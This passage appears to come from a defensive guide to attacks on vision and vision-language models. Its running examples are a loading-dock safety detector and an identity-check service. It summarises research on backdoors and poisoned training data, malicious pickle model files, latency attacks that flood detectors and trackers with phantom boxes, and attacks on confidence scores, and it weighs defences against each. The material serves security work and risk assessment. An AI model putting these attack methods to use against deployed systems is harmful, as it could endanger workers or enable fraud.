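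Storing the 980 refused cards as forgeries could correct the error. But the service also refuses some honest customers, and labelling their documents as forgeries would teach the model to refuse more honest customers. Neither approval nor refusal is a trustworthy label, because both come from the model the service is trying to improve.

The size of the effect depends on how many similar documents the service receives. Twenty forgeries make up 0.02 per cent of 100,000 monthly approvals, but if they imitate a card from a country with only 500 approvals a month, they make up 4 per cent of the examples for that kind of card.

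The service can break the loop by taking its labels from evidence that the model didn't produce, such as a passport's signed chip or an employee's check of a random sample. Waiting several months before using an approved image gives fraud time to come to light. The service can also limit how many examples it accepts from one device, address or group of similar documents.

The dock can develop the same problem without an attacker. If it saves training frames with the detector's own boxes as labels, a worker the detector missed in fog is labeled as empty floor.

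### Model files that run code

A model file can also contain malicious code. Many Python tools save models in a format called pickle, which includes instructions for rebuilding the model. The computer follows those instructions when it loads the file, and an attacker can add one that runs a command. The command runs before the model processes any images, and the model may work perfectly afterwards. PyTorch, the software behind many detectors, commonly uses pickle inside its .pt files. Since version 2.6, it loads only weights and a few simple types by default, but older versions and programs that turn off this restriction are still exposed.

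Safetensors is a safer format because it holds only the numbers and a short description of how they are arranged. ONNX stores the model as a list of standard operations, although some models need extra code to run. A business should also check what else is in the download, since a safe weights file may come with a Python script that the loading program runs. If only a pickle file is available, an employee can convert it on an isolated machine.

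Changing the format doesn't remove a backdoor. The backdoor is in the weights, and a safe format copies them faithfully.

Real attacks with malicious model files are better documented than backdoors in vision models. Security companies have found model files with hidden commands on public model-sharing sites. Researchers ran all the backdoor experiments described here on their own models, and they report no case of a criminal using a trigger against a working business camera. This is limited reassurance, because a successful attack with a trigger such as a printed patch would look like an ordinary missed detection.

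### Checking the training data

Provenance records list where each image came from, who labelled it and when. They let a business find and remove everything from a suspicious source, though they don't prevent poisoning. The records should include a checksum for the labels as well as the images, because the umbrella attack changed no pixels. A checksum only detects changes made after it was calculated, so it can't detect poisoning that happened before a dataset was published. Someone also has to be responsible for the records. Zhang and colleagues assign secure data management to data engineers, and security testing and incident response to a separate specialist.

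Relabelling a sample is a good check on an outside firm. If 1.5 per cent of the dock's images have false labels, a random sample of 200 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The reviewer might dismiss one missing box as carelessness, so the operator should look for a pattern in the errors. If boxes are missing from ten people who all have the same sticker, the omissions are unlikely to be an accident.

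Software can also search for near-duplicates and for images unlike the rest. Duplicate checks are useful against a fraudster who submits many versions of one forged card. Outlier checks are less dependable against a careful attacker. *MTAttack* (2025) describes an attack that plants several backdoors in a vision-language model at once. The attack remained highly successful even after the researchers removed the 20 per cent of examples that a recent tool for finding poisoned data rated most suspicious. Natural triggers are even harder to detect this way, because a photo of somebody with an umbrella is not unusual.

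### Checking the model

A trusted holdout set contains images that the business took and labelled itself and has never shared with a supplier. It is the best protection against contaminated retraining, because its labels don't come from the system's own decisions. It can reveal a backdoor only if it includes the trigger. The dock's operator can make that more likely by photographing people with objects that a thief could carry or wear, such as umbrellas, hats, stickers and printed shirts.

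The operator should then compare the results group by group. If the set shows 5,000 people, 50 of them under umbrellas, missing 49 of those 50 lowers the detector's overall detection rate by only about one percentage point, but its rate for people under umbrellas falls to 2%.

Trigger search looks for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. The software starts with a random pattern, adjusts it until it makes the model fail on many clean images, and reports a problem if an unusually small pattern is enough. The method assumes the trigger is a small, fixed pattern. Zhao and colleagues argue that it can't find a trigger that is a relationship between two objects, such as a person beneath an umbrella, though they give no figures for this. They tested a different defence, which examines images while the detector is running, and it flagged only one of 30 pictures in which the backdoor hid a person.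 Trigger search can also raise false alarms, because adversarial patches can make a model fail even if it has no backdoor.

Repairing a backdoored model by fine-tuning it on clean images gives mixed results. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, and the disappearance attack still succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time in most cases. A business with thousands of trusted images might do better, but *MTAttack* kept a success rate above 80 per cent after fine-tuning on twice as many clean examples as its researchers had used for poisoning. Zhou and colleagues also tried resetting a fifth of their model's modules, which lowered the attack's success rate only to 90.4 per cent.

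Pruning removes units that stay inactive on clean images, on the theory that the backdoor depends on them. An attacker who expects this can train the backdoor into units that the detector needs to work normally. Dunnett and colleagues did not test pruning because existing methods are made for image classifiers and would have to be adapted considerably for detectors. A supplier that claims to have cleaned a detector by pruning should show the results of adaptive attacks on that detector.

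### Signed models, staged release and rollback

A digital signature on the model file stops an intruder from replacing the dock's detector on the server or in transit, if the software refuses unsigned files. It doesn't protect against poisoned training data, because an honest supplier will unknowingly sign the backdoored model. A signature is more useful if it also covers a record of the data, code and base model used in training, so investigators can trace a fault to its source.

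In a staged release, the operator first runs the new detector alongside the old one on live video, while only the old one can stop the belt. An employee reviews frames in which the old detector finds a person and the new one doesn't. The new detector then controls one dock for a few weeks before the operator installs it at the others. This should reveal a general decline in detection, including much of the damage from contaminated retraining, but it won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody wears during the trial.

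To be able to roll back to an earlier model, the operator has to keep that model's threshold and resizing settings too, because a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in two versions. The previous version may also be unsafe. If poisoned images entered the collection in March and the operator retrains every month, the models from April, May and June could all have the backdoor. The operator therefore needs several older versions, and provenance records to work out which came before the poisoned images.

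## Attacks that make the system too slow to act

A latency attack is an input that slows a system down, whether or not it also makes the output wrong. A detector can find every worker in the danger zone and still fail to protect them if the stop signal leaves a second late. Ordinary accuracy tests can't reveal this weakness because they compare the detector's boxes with the correct ones and don't measure how long the detector took.

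### Deadlines, slack and tardiness

A deadline is the latest moment when a result is still useful. Suppose a worker who steps into the dock's danger zone can reach the moving parts in 750 milliseconds, and the belt takes 300 milliseconds to stop. The system then has 450 milliseconds to detect the worker and send the stop signal. The account service can take several seconds to check a selfie, because a delay only inconveniences the applicant.

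Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of this research, measure punctuality with two quantities:

slack = deadline − completion time

tardiness = completion time − deadline, or zero if the result is on time

Engineers often set a tighter deadline for video, requiring the system to finish each frame before the next one arrives. At 30 frames a second, that is 33.3 milliseconds. Suppose the dock's operator has replaced the old detector, which took 80 milliseconds per frame, with one that takes 15.2. Each frame now has 18.1 milliseconds of slack. If an attack raises the processing time to 41.4 milliseconds, the slack becomes −8.1 milliseconds and the first frame's tardiness is 8.1 milliseconds.

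An eight-millisecond delay on one frame would not matter, but the delays add up if the system processes every frame in order. It finishes the hundredth frame about 0.8 seconds late, and the belt moves 80 centimetres in that time. The accumulated delay uses up the dock's 450 milliseconds after about two seconds of attack. After a minute, the system is working on a frame that is nearly 12 seconds old.

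If the system instead keeps only the newest waiting frame, it processes about 24 of every 30 frames, and each result is at most about 75 milliseconds old. The system then has plenty of time to stop the belt, even under the same attack.

### How false boxes slow a detector

To reduce overlapping boxes to one per object, detection software commonly uses non-maximum suppression (NMS):

1. Discard every candidate box that scores below a threshold, such as 0.25.
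2. Sort the rest by score.
3. Keep the highest-scoring box, compare it with all the others and discard those that overlap it too much.
4. Repeat step 3 with the next remaining box until none is left.

In an ordinary picture, few candidates pass the first step, and each box that NMS keeps eliminates several others. If no boxes overlap enough to eliminate each other, NMS has to compare every pair. That takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n candidates, so doubling the candidates roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. NMS would make 5,050 comparisons for 101 candidates and about 180 million for 19,000.

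An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation that lifts thousands of meaningless candidates, which researchers call phantom objects, just above the threshold. The attacker makes the boxes small so that fewer of them overlap. The attacker calculates the perturbation from the model's gradient, as in other attacks of this kind, but aims for more boxes instead of a wrong label.

In *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi present a latency attack called Groundswell, which calculates one pattern and applies it to every frame. The attack can be made less obvious by leaving a band across the middle of the picture unchanged, where most objects in driving footage appear. A wider band preserves more genuine detections but leaves less room for phantom objects. The researchers tested Groundswell on three detectors, using an RTX 3090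 graphics card.

| Detector | Attack | Candidates entering the comparison step | Total time per frame | Original objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | None | 101 | 15.2 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv5s | Strongest setting | 19,000 | 41.4 ms | 18% |
| YOLOv5s | Intermediate setting | 17,300 | 38.4 ms | 38% |
| YOLOv5s | Stealthiest setting | 13,000 | 24.0 ms | 64% |
| YOLOv8s | None | 52 | 12.8 ms | 100% |
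| YOLOv8s | Strongest setting | 6,400 | 18.2 ms | 21% |
| YOLOv11s | None | 50 | 15.3 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv11s | Strongest setting | 7,500 | 20.9 ms | 9% |

Only the oldest detector would miss a 33.3-millisecond deadline, and only under the strongest and intermediate attack settings. Those settings also make it lose 82 and 62 per cent of the original objects, respectively. At the dock, failing to detect workers would be more serious than the delay. Xia and colleagues say the strongest setting increases the number of candidates more than 300-fold and processing time by about 250 per cent, but the increases calculated from their measurements are about 188-fold and 172 per cent.

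Graphics processors make many comparisons at once, which helps explain why NMS took only 18 times as long with 19,000 candidates as with 101. Attacks can do more harm on the small computers a business might mount beside a camera. In *Overload* (2023), an earlier attack made YOLOv5s about 13 times slower on an NVIDIA Jetson NX, where a frame normally took about 16 milliseconds.

Xia and colleagues suggest putting the Groundswell pattern on the camera lens as a sticker or projecting it onto a surface, but they tested it only by changing digital images. Darkening the images weakened the attack. A pattern designed for normal brightness produced 6,132 candidates instead of 15,505, and a version trained for varied brightness produced 9,555. Someone who can alter every frame of the dock's video could more simply replay footage of an empty floor.

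An attacker can also build the weakness into a model through its training data. In *Event Burst Trigger*, Baek, Lee and Lee (2026) added a trigger to training examples and surrounded it with dense, overlapping false boxes. When the trigger appeared later, NMS took up to 38 times as long. NMS removed most of the extra boxes as duplicates, so the final output looked nearly normal. The experiment used event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full pictures, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on an ordinary security camera.

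### Detectors without duplicate removal

Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, don't need NMS because they are trained to propose one box per object. They fill a fixed number of output slots for every frame, so their running time hardly depends on the picture.

The tracker's workload still varies, because it has to match each new box from the detector with an object it already follows. With five boxes and five tracks, it checks 25 possible pairs. With 100 boxes and 300 tracks, it checks 30,000, and finding the best overall match can take even longer. Trackers also keep lost objects in memory for a while, commonly 30 frames, so phantom objects from one frame add work in later ones.

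In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. They trained patterns separately for each detector and applied them to driving footage not used in training. The table shows how much the detector and tracker slowed down in total, and the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline. The column headings give the largest change to any pixel value, and 8/255 is the standard limit.

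| Detector and tracker | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n, ByteTrack | 1.47×, 0% missed | 2.59×, 0% | 6.90×, 62% |
| YOLO26-n, ByteTrack | 1.18×, 0% | 3.08×, 0% | 3.10×, 0% |
| RT-DETR-l, ByteTrack | 1.09×, 0% | 1.41×, 0% | 1.90×, 26% |
| YOLOv10-n, OC-SORT | 2.11×, 0% | 4.37×, 17% | 13.54×, 100% |
| YOLO26-n, OC-SORT | 1.37×, 0% | 5.17×, 69% | 5.09×, 72% |

The detectors' running time changed by at most about 1 per cent. At the standard limit, the slowdown with ByteTrack was modest and no frame missed its deadline. ByteTrack began to miss deadlines only at four times that limit, but OC-SORT, a slower tracker, missed many at twice the limit.

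BoT-SORT, which can also correct for camera movement, missed between 6 and 70 per cent of deadlines at half the standard limit, even though the attack had almost no effect at that level. The correction step takes a long time on any picture. A dock camera doesn't move, so its operator could turn that step off and free up more time than most defences would.

The attacker needs access to the detector's internals and the ability to change the pixels as they pass from the camera to the detector. Gu and colleagues leave printed or projected versions of *TrackFlood* to future work.

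### Evidence that the threat is overstated

*Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis et al., 2025) tested the four NMS attacks with public code under more realistic conditions and concluded that published attacks, in their current form, are "just fantasy". The tests used the researchers' own evaluation method, EVADE, and covered 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms and three image collections.

The attacks did not produce the delays their inventors claimed. A pattern made for one YOLO version or size didn't work on another, so an attacker has to know exactly which model the target uses. Two of the attacks use one pattern for all pictures, and these patterns failed on a different image collection, even when both collections showed driving scenes. The attacks still worked after the researchers converted a model to another file format.

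Monteuuis and colleagues concluded that the attacks could not make NMS take longer than 100 to 500 milliseconds on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, the delay could reach two seconds with YOLOv5 but stayed under 500 milliseconds with YOLOv8, which passes at most about 8,000 candidates to NMS instead of 25,000. They also report that three defences worked: a lower cap on reported boxes, a program that removes perturbations from pictures, and JPEG compression.

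In their survey, Gu and colleagues accept that these findings are strong evidence against the attacks' practical importance, but they have several reservations. The conclusion about hardware is partly a calculation, because Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS with artificial numbers of candidates and compared the results with typical time limits, rather than timing every attack on every platform.

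The box cap raises a more serious concern. Lowering the cap from the default of 300 to 10 reduced the number of boxes reported under attack from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8. But the software applies the cap after NMS finishes its comparisons, so the lower count doesn't show that NMS ran any faster. A cap of 10 would also discard real people and vehicles on a busy street.

The perturbation-removal program brought the number of boxes back to normal in the reported tests. JPEG compression was less consistent and left 55 boxes in one test on YOLOv8. None of the tests involved an attacker who had designed the pattern to survive the cleaning.

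The study also covers only one family of detectors. It leaves out DetStorm, a projector-based attack, because the attack's code isn't public. DetStorm's developers report delays of up to 8.1 seconds, so the strongest published claim about a physical attack still needs an independent test.

Two of the survey's researchers also worked on *TrackFlood*, so they are not neutral about how important latency attacks are. But their objection to the box cap depends only on the order of steps in the software, which anyone can check.

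If a dock uses a free detector unchanged, an attacker could calculate the pattern with the same detector and footage from the dock's fixed camera. The need to match the model and the scene therefore gives such a dock little protection.

### When a slower model becomes a failed system

A large slowdown in one stage may hardly affect the whole pipeline. Gu and colleagues give a simple rule for stages that run one after another. Suppose the pipeline normally takes time T, one stage accounts for a share f of it, and an attack makes that stage A times slower. The whole pipeline becomes

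1 + f(A − 1)

times slower, and it misses a deadline D only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

In the Groundswell tests on YOLOv5s, NMS normally took 1.7 of the 15.2 milliseconds, or about 11 per cent. NMS would have to become about 12 times slower for the system to miss a 33.3-millisecond deadline. The strongest attack setting made it 18 times slower, enough to miss the deadline, but the stealthiest made it only about seven times slower. An attack would have to make NMS about 257 times slower to use up the dock's 450 milliseconds on a single frame.

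Another attack, SlowTrack, made the tracking stage 454 times slower on average but the whole pipeline only 28 times slower. Suppliers and researchers who quote a slowdown should therefore say which stage it refers to and how much extra delay the whole system could tolerate.

The formula covers a single frame, so it doesn't include delays from a growing queue or from phantoms that stay in the tracker's memory. It also assumes that nothing else is using the processor. If one computer handles cameras from four docks, an attack on one camera can delay the stop signal at all four.

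The effect of a late result depends on the decision rule. If a "person" detection arrives after the timeout, the system may treat it as no detection, and a rule that takes no detection to mean an empty floor will then keep the conveyor belt running.

### Long answers from vision-language models

A vision-language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It stops when it produces an end marker or reaches the operator's length limit. An attacker can slow it down with an image that delays the end marker, so the model keeps producing long or repetitive text.

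The survey describes an attack called Verbose Images, which used small pixel changes to make four models write answers about eight times as long as usual. On one of the two image collections tested, response times rose between twofold and 24-fold, depending on the model. A later attack that needed no access to the models' internals was weaker, lengthening answers by up to 128 per cent and response times by up to 115 per cent.

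The operator's settings determine much of the possible damage. Suppose the invoice reader normally uses 60 tokens to fill in its six fields but is allowed up to 6,000. An attack that makes it reach the limit produces an answer 100 times as long as normal. With a limit of 200 tokens, the same attack produces an answer just over three times as long.

A token limit works well as a control because each token requires one more step of computation. The limit therefore caps the work of writing the answer, though not the work of processing the image. The software should treat an answer that reaches the limit as incomplete and send the invoice to an employee. A limit of 200 tokens would be too low for a model that transcribes whole contracts, because honest customers with long documents would get incomplete results.

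### Flooding the service with requests

An attacker can also overload a system by sending a large number of ordinary pictures. Suppose the account service can process ten applications a second and normally receives six. If an attacker sends five more a second, the queue grows by one application every second. After ten minutes, 600 applications are waiting and a new applicant waits a minute.

Limits on requests per device and address help against floods of requests, although an attacker who controls thousands of hijacked cameras can spread the requests among them. They help less against latency attacks, in which a single picture of normal size can require an unusual amount of processing.

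An attack called GateDrain overloads a system without sending any extra requests. It targets services in which a small model answers easy cases and passes uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. According to the survey, slightly altered pictures raised the share of cases sent to the larger model from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent. In a simulated queue, the 99th-percentile response time for honest requests rose about tenfold.

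GateDrain's developers also tested a cap on the total work the cloud model accepts from users who haven't logged in. It cut that response time from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds during a flood of requests from many false identities. However, it refused 52.1 per cent of the uncertain pictures from honest users without a login, up from 2.8 per cent, and those users received the small model's answer instead.

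The account service would face the same trade-off, because people opening their first account have no login yet. Uncertain applications also wait in a queue of this kind until employees review them, and hiring more reviewers takes longer than adding servers.

### Capping the work

A work budget is a fixed cap on how many items a compute-intensive processing stage will accept. The cap applies whether or not the system detects an attack, so an attacker can't get around it by making a picture look harmless. To protect NMS, the software must apply the cap before the comparisons start. If it accepts only the 1,000 highest-scoring candidates, NMS makes at most about 500,000 comparisons, however many phantoms the picture contains.

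The default settings may not provide this protection. Ultralytics, the software behind many YOLO detectors, caps the candidates entering NMS at 30,000, but YOLOv5 can't produce that many, so the cap has no effect on that model. Gu and colleagues found no published test of how much a lower cap would shorten NMS under attack, so the operator should measure this on its own hardware.

A cap on how many boxes the tracker receives from each frame can discard genuine detections. Gu and colleagues applied such a cap in the *TrackFlood* tests. The table shows the share of boxes from unaltered footage that passed the cap, and the slowdown under attack at the standard limit.

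| Detector | Maximum boxes per frame | Ordinary detections kept | Slowdown under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-l | No cap | 100% | 1.08× |
| RT-DETR-l | 40 | 97% | 1.07× |
| RT-DETR-l | 10 | 42% | 1.01× |
| YOLO26-n | No cap | 100% | 1.17× |
| YOLO26-n | 10 | 95% | 1.10× |
| YOLO26-n | 5 | 67% | 1.03× |

Losing 58 per cent of ordinary detections to avoid an 8 per cent slowdown is a poor trade-off, especially since no frame missed its deadline without the cap. A dock where no more than eight people work at once could set a cap of 50 and lose almost no detections. Its operator should still allow for pallets and vehicles when setting the cap, because their detection boxes count towards it too.

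An attacker who knows about the cap may try to give the phantoms higher scores than the real people, so that the software discards the people. The system should therefore treat reaching the cap as a fault and alert someone, since it may have kept the wrong boxes.

Caps inside the tracker have performed better against a stronger attack. The survey describes TrackShield, which sets its caps at a level ordinary footage exceeds only 1 per cent of the time. When SlowTrack raised tracking time to 140 milliseconds, the caps alone reduced it to 12.6. Removing likely phantom tracks cut it to 6.3 and lowered the share of missed 50-millisecond deadlines from 100 to 0.7 per cent.

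TrackShield limits the delay but doesn't restore the tracker's accuracy under attack. It also protects only the matching step. With a different tracker, comparing people's appearance, which happens before TrackShield's caps apply, took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking. Operators need a limit on the work done in every stage whose workload depends on the picture, as well as a time limit for the whole pipeline.

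Adversarial training can reduce the number of phantom objects a detector reports. In *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), it raised a detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on a Jetson Orin NX. This is useful on small hardware, but training doesn't cap the amount of processing a new attack could cause.

### Timeouts, dropped frames and monitoring

A timeout limits delay by stopping work that has taken too long, but the result may be missing or incomplete. Ultralytics, for example, can abandon the remaining pictures in a batch when NMS exceeds a time limit. If the batch contains frames from several docks, an attack on one camera could leave the others without results. The software has to report "no result" separately from "no people", so that the decision rule can specify whether a missing result stops the belt.

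Dropping old frames prevents a queue, but it doesn't reduce the time needed to process each frame. If an attack raises that time to 500 milliseconds, the system processes two frames a second. A rule that stops the belt only when two consecutive results show a person then takes at least a second, more than twice the time available. The operator should express such rules in milliseconds as well as frames.

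Each result should also include the time the camera captured the picture. The conveyor's controller can then reject a result older than 450 milliseconds, even if it has just arrived. This requires synchronised clocks, and the controller also needs to detect when results stop arriving.

Average processing time is a poor warning sign. Suppose 980 of 1,000 frames take 15 milliseconds each and the other 20 take 500. The average is less than 25 milliseconds, which looks safe. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles of processing time. The 99th percentile, for example, is the time within which 99% of frames are finished. Here it is 500 milliseconds, while the other two are 15.

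The operator should also record the longest run of missed deadlines. Twenty slow frames spread over a day may do no harm, but 20 in a row would leave the dock with badly delayed results for ten seconds. Logging the number of candidates and tracks for each frame helps find the cause. If processing time rises while those counts stay normal, the operator should look for another program on the machine, an overheated processor or a network fault. If the counts jump from 100 to 10,000 on a quiet night, someone should look at the picture and check the camera's lens.

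## How a corrupted image becomes a wrong decision

An attack on an image model causes a loss only when the business acts on the model's output. Much of the damage therefore depends on the rule that turns the output into a decision, and the business can change that rule without retraining the model.

### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose the account service can approve an application immediately or send it to an employee for review. Let p be the probability that the application is fraudulent. C_FP is the cost of a false positive, here the time an employee spends reviewing an honest application. C_FN is the cost of a false negative, here opening an account for a fraudster.

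Reviewing an application costs (1 − p) · C_FP on average, because the service wastes the employee's time only if the applicant is honest. Approving it costs p · C_FN on average. Reviewing is cheaper when

(1 − p) · C_FP < p · C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a review costs $20 and a fraudulent account costs $2,000, the service should review any application with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being forged (20/2,020), even one that is 98 per cent likely to be honest. The formula omits the $20 spent reviewing a real forgery, but including it only raises the threshold from 0.99 to 1 per cent. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits C. K. Chow's 1970 work with establishing the best threshold for a system that can decline to decide at a known cost.

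The formula also assumes that employees catch every forgery. If they catch only 60 per cent, reviewing a forgery prevents an average loss of $1,200 instead of $2,000, and the threshold rises to about 1.6 per cent.

Each action needs its own threshold. If asking for another selfie costs the service $1, it should ask whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 0.05 per cent. If refusing an honest applicant costs $300 in lost business, it should refuse only when that probability exceeds 13 per cent.

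The same calculation shows a problem with the dock's rule, which stops the belt when a "person" box scores at least 0.5. If that score were a true probability, the threshold would make sense only if a needless stop cost as much as an injury. With a needless stop at $10 and an injury at $500,000, the belt should stop at a probability of 0.002 per cent. The operator can't just set the threshold to that number, because detectors give very low scores to background clutter too, and the belt would hardly ever run. Only better evidence, such as a second kind of sensor, would let the operator avoid both the injuries and the constant stops.

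### When an attacker chooses the input

The rule requires a probability, but a model's score is at best an estimate based on past cases. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 past applications with a fraud score of 0.002 were fraudulent. The score is accurate, and the service correctly approves these applications without review.

A fraudster then adjusts a forged card until the model gives it the same score, and submits 100 versions under different names. The group with that score now contains 120 frauds among 10,100 applications, or 1.2 per cent, so the service ought to review all of them. But the model still gives each one a score of 0.002, including the fraudster's own, for which the true probability of fraud is 100 per cent.

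Some methods for declining uncertain cases come with a mathematical guarantee that limits errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a study of text models, notes that one such guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that new cases come from the same mix as the cases used to set the threshold. An attacker deliberately breaks this assumption. The study also distinguishes the share of all cases that end in a wrong answer from the share of given answers that are wrong. If a system decides only 1,000 of 100,000 applications itself and gets 50 wrong, its error rate is 0.05 per cent of all applications but 5 per cent of those it decided. A buyer should ask which rate a supplier's guarantee covers.

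Recalibration adjusts scores to match observed outcomes, but the usual methods can't repair this damage. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that these methods preserve the order of the scores. If the model scores a forgery as more genuine than an honest customer's worn passport, the forgery will still rank higher after recalibration, so no threshold can accept the passport and refuse the forgery.

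*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* also considers dishonest model operators. For example, a company that runs identity checks for other businesses could claim to be uncertain about applicants it would rather not serve. The paper proposes a way to verify that the reported confidence came from the model.

### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) adapts two standard attack methods to do this. The adapted attacks make small changes to an image and keep a change only if it moves the confidence in the desired direction and leaves the predicted label the same.

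The table shows results for a conventional model that classified German traffic signs with 97.2 per cent accuracy. The attacker could send images and see scores but had no access to the model's internals. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Aim of the attack | Average confidence | Calibration error | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
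| No attack | 98.0% | 1.9 | |
| Lower the confidence | 59.1% | 39.6 | 103 |
| Raise the confidence | 99.8% | 2.9 | 1 |
| Lower it for correct answers and raise it for wrong ones | 59.7% | 41.9 | 102 |

Raising the confidence is more dangerous to the account service than the average suggests, because a fraudster needs the model to be highly confident in only one mistake. If the model wrongly labels his forgery as genuine with a confidence of 0.72, the service sends it to an employee, but at 0.99 the service approves it automatically. The average effect looks almost harmless because the model was already confident and usually right.

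Obadinma and colleagues found it easier to lower the model's confidence than to raise it. For traffic signs classified with about 90 per cent confidence, they needed a median of eight queries to lower confidence by ten points and 63 to raise it by the same amount. An attacker who wants to overload employees with uncertain cases therefore has less work than one who wants to avoid human review.

Software for detecting adversarial images often missed these attacks. On traffic signs, one detector had an AUC of 0.99 against the ordinary version of the attack, but 0.83 when the attack lowered the model's confidence and 0.50, no better than guessing, when the attack raised it. Against attacks that used the model's internals, the detector did much better on traffic signs, with an AUC of at least 0.95, but not on a collection of everyday objects.

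These experiments used image classifiers and direct changes to pixels, so they apply more to uploaded files than to the dock's camera. Withholding scores makes the black-box version harder, as it does with other query attacks.

Standard adversarial training isn't a complete defence either. It reduces wrong labels under attack but, according to *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), doesn't directly make the model's uncertainty more reliable. The paper proposes also penalising the model during training when an attack changes its confidence. Selective risk, tested with the attack included, is the measure to ask a supplier for. It is the error rate among the cases that the system decides itself. Obadinma and colleagues tested a wide range of defences, including two of their own, and still found significant limitations.

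### A month of identity checks

Even with reliable scores, the number of wrong decisions depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the account service handles 100,000 identity checks in a month, and 500 of them are attacks. It wrongly accepts 10 per cent of attacks (its APCER) and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of genuine users (its BPCER).

- Of the 500 attacks, 50 pass and 450 fail.
- Of the 99,500 genuine applicants, the service refuses 995.
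- The service refuses 1,445 applications altogether, and 995 of those refusals, or 69 per cent, are wrong.

A check that rejects one honest applicant for every 100 it accepts can still be wrong about most of the people it rejects, because honest applicants outnumber attackers by 199 to one. The next table keeps the same error rates and changes only the number of attacks.

| Attacks in the month | Attacks that pass | Genuine applicants refused | Share of refusals that are wrong |
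|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | about 1,000 | 96% |
| 500 | 50 | 995 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 950 | 17% |

A supplier that tests its product on equal numbers of forged and genuine documents will report far fewer wrong refusals than its customers experience.

Baltimore's city schools provide a real example, though it involves weapon scanners at entrances instead of cameras. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning at 27 schools. About 30 per cent trigger an alert, or roughly 4,200 a day, nearly all for items such as laptops and drink containers. Staff checked alerts throughout the previous school year and, according to the school system, found no weapons, though this doesn't prove that nobody brought one in.

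The account service can afford to review all 1,445 refusals, which would cost $28,900 and could give accounts to up to 995 honest customers. But if employees wrongly approve one in ten of the 450 stopped attacks, another 45 fraudsters will get accounts, almost doubling the original 50.

Reviewing every approval would not be worthwhile. Only 50 of the 98,555 approved applications are fraudulent, so the expected loss is about $1 per approval, far less than the $20 cost of a review.

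### Repeated attempts

The monthly figures assume that each attacker tries once. With five independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent

so about 205 of 500 attackers would get an account instead of 50.

Honest customers also need to retry, since a blurred photo is a common reason for refusal. If their errors are independent too, a second try reduces the number of honest customers refused from 995 to about ten, but raises the number of successful attackers from 50 to 95. The next three tries help almost no honest customers and let in another 110 attackers, so a limit of two automatic tries is much better than five.

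Real attempts are rarely independent. An honest applicant with a damaged passport may fail every time, as may a fraudster who keeps submitting the same bad forgery. A careful fraudster learns from each refusal, which makes his later attempts more likely to succeed. The service can limit what he learns by giving the same general message for every refusal, but honest applicants then get less help.

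The limit on attempts must apply to the device, the document and the face as well as the applicant's name. In Group-IB's loan case, fraudsters made an average of 92 attempts per device. If each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance of success, at least one of 92 would almost certainly succeed.

### Voting across frames

Video gives the dock several chances to detect the same person. Suppose its detector misses a person in 10 per cent of frames, and the belt stops when at least five of nine consecutive frames show someone in the danger zone. The system then fails only if the detector misses the person in at least five frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is

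Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0009

or about 0.09 per cent, where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of nine. Voting appears to make the system over 100 times more reliable. Nine frames take 0.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, which fits within the dock's 450 milliseconds if the detector keeps up.

The calculation is wrong when one cause affects all the frames. Suppose that in two of every 100 crossings, glare or an unusual coat makes the detector miss the person in every frame. The voting system then fails in about 2.1 per cent of crossings instead of 0.09 per cent. Nearly all of these failures come from the shared cause, so adding frames would hardly help.

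Majority voting over nine frames gives no protection against a patch that hides a thief in every frame, and almost none against a patch that works in 90 per cent of frames. In the second case, the detector has to find the thief in at least five of the nine frames, with a 10 per cent chance in each. Voting therefore raises the thief's chance of staying hidden from 90 per cent in a single frame to 99.9 per cent across the group.

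A lower requirement works better against such a patch. If detections in any two of nine frames stop the belt, the thief has about a 23 per cent chance of triggering a stop in each group of nine. A three-second crossing contains ten groups, so he has about a 92 per cent chance of triggering at least one stop, compared with less than 1 per cent under the majority rule. The lower requirement also causes more needless stops, since false detections need to appear in only two frames. The operator should choose the number of detections required using recordings of the site, and test the rule on people the detector finds hard to see.

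### Several models or cameras

Adding another model also helps less when the models share errors. If two forgery detectors each accept 10 per cent of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of attacks pass both. In the example month, that is five attacks instead of 50. If half of the forgeries that fool one detector also fool the other, 25 attacks pass. Requiring both detectors to approve roughly doubles the number of honest applicants refused, from 995 to about 1,980 if those errors are independent.

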